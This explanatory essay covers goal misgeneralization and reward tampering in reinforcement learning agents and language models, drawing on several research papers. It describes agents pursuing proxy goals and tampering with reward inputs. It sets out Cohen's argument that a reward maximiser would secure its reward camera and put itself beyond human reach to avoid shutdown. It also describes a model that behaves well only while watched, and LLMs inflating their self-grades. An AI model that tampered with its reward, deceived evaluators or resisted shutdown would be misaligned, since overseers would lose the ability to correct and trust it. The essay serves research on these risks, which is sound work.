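Suppose that in CoinRun the agent can pursue either the coin or the right-hand end of the level, and that both goals earn 10 points in 99.9% of the training levels. In the remaining 0.1% the coin is somewhere else, and running to the end earns nothing unless the agent happens to touch the coin on the way. The wrong goal then costs at most

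0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points per level on average.

The wrong goal lowers the agent's average reward from 10 points to 9.99. An agent that dies in 2% of levels loses an average of 0.2 points, twenty times as much. Cutting its deaths from 2% to 1.9% would raise its average reward as much as switching to the right goal. A designer who only watched the scores wouldn't notice the difference, because such an agent's average over 1,000 levels varies by about 0.04 points by chance.

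Training does push the agent somewhat towards the right goal. When the agent runs past a misplaced coin, its return falls well short of the critic's prediction, and the update makes those moves less likely. But this happens at most once in a thousand levels, and the other 999 keep making "go right" more likely. The agent also has to try turning back for the coin before it can learn to do so.

If no training level separates the two goals, an agent pursuing the wrong one loses no reward in training, and more training doesn't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal version of this point. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every optimal policy for the second does very badly on the first. Then a training method that guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally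 in training may produce an agent that pursues the second objective.

Shah and colleagues give an example without any neural network. An assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from her past bookings by giving weights to cost, stops and night flights. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. In one training example Alice chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over two alternatives:

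| Flight | Alice's true score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice chose in each training example, because avoiding a stop decided all of those choices. The assistant is then offered two non-stop flights, a day flight for 3 and a night flight for 9. Alice would score them −3 and −12, but the assistant scores them 3 and 11 and books the night flight.

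### What tips the balance

When two goals earn nearly the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on chance and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or that come up more often than the rewarded event. Keys, for example, come up more often than opened chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

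It is hard to predict which proxy a given network will find simple. The 89% preference for the yellow gem looks like a bias towards colour. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In the original game, shrinking the picture for the agent made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so they first removed this difference. Most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

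The network receives the screen as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. On a black background, an agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid can detect a green line just as well, but a red line doesn't show up there. Which grid an agent relies on is arbitrary, and it changed when only the random seed was different. This is only a partial explanation, because how much an agent preferred the green line to the red one accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them navigated well yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

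Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in other mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some on one goal and others on two in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs. The agents tended to pick objects with the shape of their training goal over objects with its colour, and agents trained on two goals kept some preference for features of the first.

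Brown and Young built a small model to predict these choices. In its simplest form, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features equally until the total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and every value starts at 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. A black cross then already has a value of 2 because of its shape, so training on it raises black only to 1 and cross to 3. Without the training on the red cross, black would have reached 2.

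The second stage doesn't lower the value of red, so a red cross now has a value of 5 and a black cross has a value of 4. The odds of choosing one object over another depend on the difference in their values, and a difference of 1 gives odds of e to 1. An agent whose latest training rewarded only black crosses would therefore choose the red cross 73% of the time.

In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages. They tested one type of network on one type of maze, with a single random seed per agent. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains relatively little of the overall variation.

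The proxy can also depend on the situation. A single goal doesn't describe the mouse in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which went to the cheese in some mazes and to where the cheese had been during training in others. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while predicting from a few features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for walking distance.

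### Varied training and minimax regret

Training in more varied situations could help, as the 2% result suggests, but someone has to think of the variations first, and nobody can list everything that stays fixed in the training data. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants after she has come to prefer video calls. They also suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever any of them disagree, but such a system might ask far too often.

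Another approach is to have the training program search for levels that reveal a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose one such method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Regret is the difference between the highest possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training instead has an adversary pick the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent to reduce its regret on them. If the agent always runs to the end of the level, the adversary picks levels where the coin is somewhere else.

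The adversary needs to maximize regret rather than minimize return. If it minimized return, it could fill training with impossible levels, where every agent scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Impossible levels have zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

The paper proves one theorem about each kind of training. A level is distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy can fall more than C short of the best true return there, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. The first theorem assumes that a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in later use are distinguishing, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training might find a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in later use and falls more than βC short of the best average return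 there. With α and ε both at 0.001, β at 0.9 and C at 0.8, that policy's average return is within 0.001 of the best possible in training but more than 0.72 below it in later use.

By the second theorem, every policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in later use, whatever the mixture of levels. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. In the CoinRun example, running to the end has an average regret of 0.001 but can have a worst-case regret of 1.

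The first theorem shows that training could produce a bad policy, but it leaves out inductive bias, so it can't establish whether training will. To see what happens in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
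|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In CoinRun 2% was enough, but that isn't a general rule. In the cheese-and-dish game, much longer training made ordinary methods slightly more robust.

They tested two kinds of adversary. Both store high-regret levels and train the agent on them again, and the more advanced one also makes random edits to stored levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at smaller shares. The editing adversary did best when the researchers gave it the true maximum return for each level, and it was then very robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried.

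Outside such small games nobody knows the true maximum, so the adversary has to estimate it, for instance from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In the keys and chests game, the agent rarely does well by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimated maximum is too low and the level appears to have little regret. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

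Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate of regret that identifies challenging levels more reliably than earlier estimates. They combine it with a new way of generating levels, aiming to make agents generalise better overall. The combination consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments.

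The second theorem also has assumptions that are harder to meet outside a game. The adversary must be able to produce distinguishing levels. When the training mixture contained none, the editing adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them. The reward must be right in those unusual levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something. The guarantee also covers only situations that the training program can generate. Shah and colleagues describe a model that pursues an unwanted goal but behaves well throughout training because it knows people would otherwise shut it down. If such a model could always tell a simulated level from the real world, its regret would be low in every level the adversary could build.

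Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, studied a case where designers can't obtain rewards in new situations. They paused a maze agent's training two-thirds of the way through and showed samples of its behaviour to GPT-4, a language model. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese was always in the same place. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent finished training on the original mazes with rewards from this model.

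The agent trained with the new reward handled misplaced cheese better than an ordinary agent for seven of the ten training region sizes, and equally well for the other three. The new reward made no difference when the cheese had always been in the exact corner during training, because even a reward that distinguishes reaching the cheese from reaching the corner can't do much when both are in the same place.

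### Is this just spurious correlation?

Researchers trained an image classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. This is usually called spurious correlation, and the problem is older than the term "goal misgeneralization". A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent made the same mistake when it learned to head for the right-hand end of the level, and that calling this a goal only makes it sound more alarming. Shah and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that one can view the wolf classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization, along with a skin-cancer detector that responded to rulers in the photographs.

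The sceptic is right about the cause, because in both cases the training data fit more than one rule and inductive bias determined which one the system learned. Much of what researchers know about spurious correlations therefore applies here, including the value of varied data. The work on colour channels also supports the sceptic, since a preference that looked like a choice between colour and shape came largely from how the network detected its target.

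A classifier misled by a cue gives a single wrong label, whereas a misled agent directs its whole sequence of actions toward the wrong goal and works around obstacles along the way. This is why Ngo and colleagues' planning agent can become worse as its predictions improve.

A description of an agent's goals can also predict what it will do in untested situations. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs, and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. They were right 89.7% of the time. Training did not require such consistency, and an agent with a collection of unrelated habits might not have shown it. But consistent choices don't require planning, and Brown and Young's own model explains them by each object's similarity to the training goals.

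Describing behaviour in terms of goals is least useful for the model that asked "What's 6?". Shah and colleagues say its goal was to ask the user at least one question before answering. It is just as natural to say that the model copied the pattern of its ten examples, which all began with a question, and both descriptions predict the same replies. With the permeable wall, "go to the wall" and "go right" predicted different behaviour, and the agent's 114 runs through the wall matched only "go right".

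## Would a perfect reward maximiser take control of its reward signal?

The CoinRun agent trained on a correct reward and still learned to run past the coin. Theorists in an older line of work leave training out and assume an agent that always takes the actions that bring it the most reward. They ask what such an agent would do if it could interfere with the process that produces the reward.

Researchers call this interference reward tampering, or wireheading. The term wireheading goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. The rats could stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button, and they pressed it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

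### AIXI and the delusion box

The standard idealised agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It treats every computer program that could have produced its past inputs as a possible description of its environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, as in the Scientist AI proposal. AIXI works out how much reward each program predicts for each course of action, averages the predictions by weight, and takes the action with the highest average.

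No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs. Theorists use it to study reward maximisation by an agent whose reasoning has no limits. AIXI's reward is one of its inputs, and nothing in the definition ties that input to what its designers intended.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents modelled on AIXI that could rewrite their own inputs. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent writes a program for the box, and the box applies it to whatever the environment sends. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that reason in the same way but score the future differently:

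- a reinforcement learning agent, which adds up its rewards
- a goal-seeking agent, which scores when its observations match a goal, and scores more if this happens sooner
- a prediction-seeking agent, which scores whenever it predicts its next observation correctly
- a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can

The reinforcement learning agent sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives probability P to the box existing, and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), since the best the agent could hope for in a world without a box is a reward of 1. It will therefore use the box once

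P > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure of the box as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of its goal for every step of delay. If it can fake the right observations in one step, while reaching the real goal takes ten, it prefers the box as soon as P exceeds 1/512. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because inputs that it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. The box is therefore a problem for goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents as well as reward-seeking ones, because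 all three can raise their scores by choosing what they observe.

The reinforcement learning agent can use the box to replace only its reward and let all other information through, so it still sees the world clearly. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output 0. With the box in use, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 whenever it isn't, so maximising reward becomes the same task as keeping its code intact. Ring and Orseau prove no general theorem here, and call their results "statements" supported by "arguments".

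According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

### Two places to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) divide the reward process into a reward function, which is usually a program on a nearby computer, the information it works on, and often a way for people to update the function.

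An agent can tamper with its reward function, for example by installing its own update that always returns the maximum. It can also tamper with the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The CoastRunners boat earned its points under the game's own rules, without tampering with the function or its inputs. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering.

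They analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else, and an arrow means that one thing can affect another. A drawing of the whole process has three routes from an action to a reward:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → sensors → observation → reward

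The agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. Designers want the agent to use the first route, so a safe design has to cut the other two. An arrow shows only that an influence is possible, so such a diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

Their running example is a grid where the agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. At each step it receives

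reward = d · (diamonds in the area) + r · (rocks in the area)

The designers want only diamonds, so d should be 1 and r should be −1. The settings mistakenly start the other way round, and they are corrected when the agent walks past a user. They are also stored on two tiles of the grid, and the agent flips a setting between −1 and 1 by stepping on its tile.

Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. It gets a reward of 1 per step if it passes the user and delivers the diamond, 2 if it goes around the user and delivers the rocks, and 3 if it goes around the user, flips d to 1 and delivers everything. An agent that maximises the reward it receives over a long game therefore takes the third option.

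In a second version of the grid, the settings are correct, but the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can pick up fake diamonds, which work like pictures taped to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The reward function still works as written, but its input is false. If the agent relies on the same camera, the fakes also block its own view, which gives it some reason not to use them. It loses that reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

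### Planning by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues build on an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007. An ordinary reward maximiser judges an imagined future by the reward function that will be in force at that time. Schmidhuber's agent judges it by the function in force now. Write s_t for the state at step t and Θ_t for the reward function at step t. At step k, the two agents choose actions to maximise

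ordinary agent: R(s_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(s_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

current-function agent: R(s_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(s_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

At the start of the grid example, rocks count +1 and diamonds −1. Flipping d and delivering everything would earn 3 per step under the altered function. Under the current function, delivering everything is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, while delivering only the rocks is worth 2, so the current-function agent gains nothing by flipping the tile.

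A drawback of this design is that the agent may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then have to clear the rocks out to make room for diamonds. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent it, because clearing out the rocks is a loss under its current reward function. Such an agent leaves the tiles alone, which prevents tampering, but it also gathers rocks and avoids the user so that it won't be corrected.

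Designers can instead make the agent plan as if its present reward function would govern everything it does later. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, and in the grid it gathers diamonds. But its plans rest on a false assumption, so it doesn't prepare for corrections it could have foreseen or protect its reward function from accidental damage.

The guarantee also needs conditions that Everitt and colleagues admit may not hold in many settings. One is that the reward function can affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people would cooperate only with an agent whose reward function they approved of, the agent would have a reason to change that function.

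Another of their designs treats the user's corrections as evidence about an intended reward function that the agent can't change. In the grid, this agent heads straight for the user because it gains by learning what the user wants. This incentive to learn may be too strong, and Everitt and colleagues mention the possibility that the agent would forcefully interrogate people. It can also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. Designers also have to specify by hand how people's feedback relates to what they want.

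None of this stops an agent from taping fake diamonds to its lens, because the current reward function would still count them. To address that, Everitt and colleagues turn to Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped up a fake diamond can still keep track of where the real one is. The reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are patterns inside a neural network. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent's model of the world must also be accurate, but argues that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

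Even if all these designs worked, they would leave a badly chosen reward, like the one in CoastRunners, as it was.

### When the signal and the world always agree

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent has a reward function to plan with. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must learn from experience what its reward depends on. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea), using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as reward.

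In the box model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the camera model, it equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit everything the agent has experienced, because the two numbers have always been the same. Telling the agent to disregard certain rewards doesn't help much, because a slightly longer camera model that makes an exception for those cases fits just as well.

From there the argument needs six premises:

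- The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
- It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box model.
- It can test the two models cheaply.
- If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably do it.
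- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The test could be a sheet of paper with a 1 on it, held in front of the camera. In AIXI's terms, suppose the camera model takes ten more bits to describe than the box model, so the agent gives it a probability of about one in a thousand. Honest work gives a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would give 1, and the test takes up one step of work. The expected gain is about 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 for every later step, so the test is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than roughly 1,500 steps, but not if it cares only about the next five.

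The paper test would refute the box model, because the reward would follow the paper. The agent's best plan would then be to make sure that the camera always sees a 1. People would switch it off if they noticed, so it would have to put itself beyond their reach before doing anything conspicuous. Even then, it would go on spending energy on protecting the camera, because any increase in the probability of full reward is an improvement. Cohen's example is an increase from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The University of Oxford summarised the conclusion as a competition for resources that would leave people without the energy to grow food.

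One of the podcast's hosts objected that an agent clever enough to do this could more easily rewrite its own memory to register a perfect reward. Cohen replied that the agent would then expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would still have to secure the computer.

#### The disputed premises

Critics mostly attack the first premise as Cohen reads it, which is that a capable agent will try to find out what produces reward and then do that. They answer, most famously in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target", that an agent can earn a great deal of reward without trying to. It could even understand exactly how the camera works and have no interest in covering it.

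In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to use its early attempts to find out what earns points, and Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately optimising reward. The argument is persuasive for agents that receive rewards while they work and have to learn from them. It has little bearing on a network like the Pong player's, which takes in no reward and stops learning when training ends. Cohen concedes that a chess program could earn superhuman amounts of reward while trying only to win at chess.

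Chess also breaks the premise about initial bias. "Reward comes from winning" is a short description of the agent's world, but the alternative has to include Earth, a computer and a memory cell that stores the result. If that took 100 extra bits, the test in the example above would be worthwhile only for an agent that cared about more than 10³⁰ steps. Cohen expects the gap to be smaller for agents that do useful work in the real world, since they have to model cameras and computers anyway. He treats misgeneralised goals like the CoinRun agent's as another failure of open-mindedness, because a capable agent that saw its rewards would try the more likely goal and change course when the reward didn't come.

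Designers can also break premises on purpose. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards gains too little from a test. An agent that assumes the worst about any untried action won't experiment. If developers seal an agent in a room with the person who rewards it, and it cares only about rewards received before the door opens, seizing control of the outside world may be impossible or useless. Cohen doubts that developers will do such things by default. In the essay, he personally estimates at most a 10% chance that every dangerously capable agent built by people who disregard his argument would happen to violate at least one premise.

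Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, later restated the result with a condition, saying that tampering combined with self-preservation is the optimal strategy for maximising reward if it is feasible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most known reward hacking is harmless and that designers can usually fix it by changing the objective. They argue that this stops being true of sufficiently capable agents that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes, for which catastrophe becomes the usual result. An agent that controlled its own reward signal would also have removed the designers' chance to fix the objective.

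### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models evaluate their own answers, which gives a model some influence over its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a model has complete control over its reward.

They began with a short proof. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action always earns 1, and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that always tampers gets

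1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step and then tampers forever gets at most r + γ / (1 − γ). This is at least 1 − r less than it would get by tampering from the start, whatever the discount factor γ. A reward maximiser therefore never takes an honest step in such a setting.

Africa and Ting then trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries by ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version. Training ran under three conditions:

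| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward | Grade minus accuracy, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score | – |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries (the Selfgrade condition), the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. For film reviews, the gap between grade and accuracy under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its sums right.

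The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used identical prompts, so the difference in their results comes from the link to reward. The gap in the Honest condition shows that the models overrated their summaries even when their grades had no effect on reward. Part of that gap may come from how the summaries were scored, since a good summary can share few words with the reference.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst in ambiguous tasks because honest success looks less certain there. The maximum grade of 1 could also explain some of the pattern. If a model judges 80% of reviews correctly, its average grade can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.2, whereas a model that scores 0.05 on summaries can inflate its grade by up to 0.95.

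The setup meets the conditions of the proof by construction, because a top grade was always available and always earned the maximum. But the models are a poor match for Ring and Orseau's agent or Cohen's, because neither model had to know that its grade set its reward, or to test any hypothesis about it. Some sampled grades were higher than others, and REINFORCE made the text of the higher ones more probable. The Selfgrade reward did not depend on the quality of the answers, so training did not push the models to improve them. Whether this counts as tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense is also debatable, since the experimenters had made the model's grade the reward. Africa and Ting call it wireheading because the model controls the measurement instead of doing the task.

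They recommend keeping evaluation separate from reward, but warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. They could not test this with their two small models.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

An agent can easily find a high grade by accident, but it can't easily stumble on a way to seize a camera and defend it against everyone who might object. By Cohen's own account, people would shut down an agent that made a clumsy attempt. Trial and error can't build up the behaviour from small rewarded steps if the early steps end the experiment. The agent would have to plan the takeover, and it would already have to be planning for reward.

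The theory assumes that kind of planning. AIXI maximises reward by definition, and Africa and Ting identify the best policy without showing that a training method will reach it. Everitt and colleagues limit their work to outer alignment. Their designs remove the incentive to tamper from an agent that optimises its reward, but they leave aside whether a network trained on that reward would optimise it.

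## Does training on reward make an agent want reward?

Ordinary descriptions of reinforcement learning suggest that training on reward produces an agent that tries to maximise it. A standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and readers can easily take that as the trained agent's aim.

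Sutton and three colleagues also made a larger claim for reward in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. To minimise its hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. The paper is about the abilities an agent would need to earn a lot of any one reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about whether a reward can express every goal.

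Their paper is about the problem an agent has to solve, not the agent itself, so we can't infer from the hypothesis what a trained network wants. They also expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. A kitchen robot would need perception, memory and language whether it earned reward for clean dishes or for praise from its user. If that is right, we can learn little about an agent's goal from its abilities.

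### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents probably won't have reward as their main goal. His essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to the task when it can have only one. For example, if it could have either pizza or the reward for eating pizza, it would choose the reward. An agent can fit this definition without representing reward internally.

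Turner explains what reward does to a learner by imagining someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it: seeing friends will be fun, the pizza shop is nearby, it is time to take out the wallet. None of these thoughts is about reward, so no thought about reward gets stronger. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have become stronger too. Turner accepts that this could lead to wireheading, but doesn't think learners end up there by default.

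He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. He suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because pressing the button changes the robot's network. A robot that understands this can predict that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek such changes. If it cares about getting trash into cans, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons and ignores trash.

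This doesn't make the button safe. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope points out that the robot might want to control the button so that people can't change its goals. The argument also depends on the robot caring about trash before it understands the button. A robot that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it does.

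#### Why convergence theorems don't settle it

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of the estimated return from every situation and repeatedly updates each entry using its neighbours. Suppose staying at home brings a reward of 1 per step forever, and a drug on the other side of the world brings a single reward of 100 on the tenth step of the journey. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at home is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the journey is worth 100 × 0.9⁹, or about 39. The updates carry the value of the drug back one step at a time until it reaches the entry for home, and the agent then chooses the journey.

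Turner says that if such theorems applied to people, people's own learning would force them to become drug addicts. The guarantee depends on the algorithm taking every option into account. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to try every action, which would soon destroy it in the real world. A policy-gradient agent that never goes to get the drug gets no update from it.

#### Selection for reward and for what goes with it

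Turner disputes the common reply that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected animals for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly the number of copies of their genes they pass on, directly or through relatives) but did not produce animals that try to maximise it.

Turner also argues more directly that reward is one more candidate among the proxies that training can't tell apart, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. He asks why an early agent in a blue room would think "putting trash away leads to reward" rather than "putting trash away leads to a blue wall".

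He also concluded that the reward a designer chooses is a tool for shaping the network and need not measure how good an outcome is. Shaping bonuses already work this way, since nobody wants the bonus for its own sake.

In a September 2023 note, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. In 2025 he revised his answer about the blue wall. He had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would let a language model think about reward early in reinforcement learning, and he now says that training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts.

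### Agents that plan

Some agents do search for reward. AIXI does so by definition, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, does something similar. AlphaZero's reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Before each move, it explores a tree of possible continuations, and a network estimates the value of the positions where the search stops.

Turner and a critic discussed AlphaZero under his later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The critic argued that tree search maximises reward directly, whereas a policy-gradient network only learns habits that have led to reward. Turner replied that he would call a planning agent "reward-driven" if most of its skill came from the search, but AlphaZero was still extremely strong with the search switched off. One can answer that a deeper search reaches the end of the game more often, where the real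 reward corrects the network's estimates. AlphaZero also learned to play safe when it was ahead, as one would expect of a program that gets no extra reward for a bigger win.

However, AlphaZero searches only through legal moves, so it pursues wins, like Cohen's chess program, and its pursuit of wins need not extend to tampering with its reward. Planners outside board games usually rely on a learned estimate of reward. *Reward Function Design* points out that such an agent uses this estimate to judge plans, and that the estimate will diverge from the true reward in unfamiliar situations. The agent pursues whatever its estimate scores highly. The CoinRun critic, for example, gave high scores to the wall.

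### Learned planners

The restriction to model-free methods may also fail to exclude agents that plan for reward. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that a simple training method with no model of the environment can still produce a network that plans for reward. It gives the example of evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can.

A simple game shows how training on reward could make an agent seek it. Suppose the game has two levers and lasts ten pulls. One lever gives a reward of 1 each time and the other gives nothing, and which lever gives the reward changes at random from game to game. The network sees the rewards it has received so far. A policy that always pulls the left lever earns 5 on average. A policy that tries the left lever and switches if it gets nothing earns 10 in half the games and 9 in the others, an average of 9.5. REINFORCE will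 tend to strengthen the second policy, which uses the rewards it has seen to seek more.

This is a good reason not to infer a network's aims from the simplicity of the algorithm that trained it. It applies to networks that see their rewards or can work out what earns them, as Cohen argued using the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each new video game. But the example doesn't show whether the network pursues the number on its screen or the process that updates its weights, and nothing in training required it to tell them apart.

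### Imperfect graders and varied tasks

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human preferences, made the main objection in the first comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that once an agent understands its situation well, choosing actions because they lead to reward tends to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. He added that gaps in exploration would preserve the goal of completing the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice.

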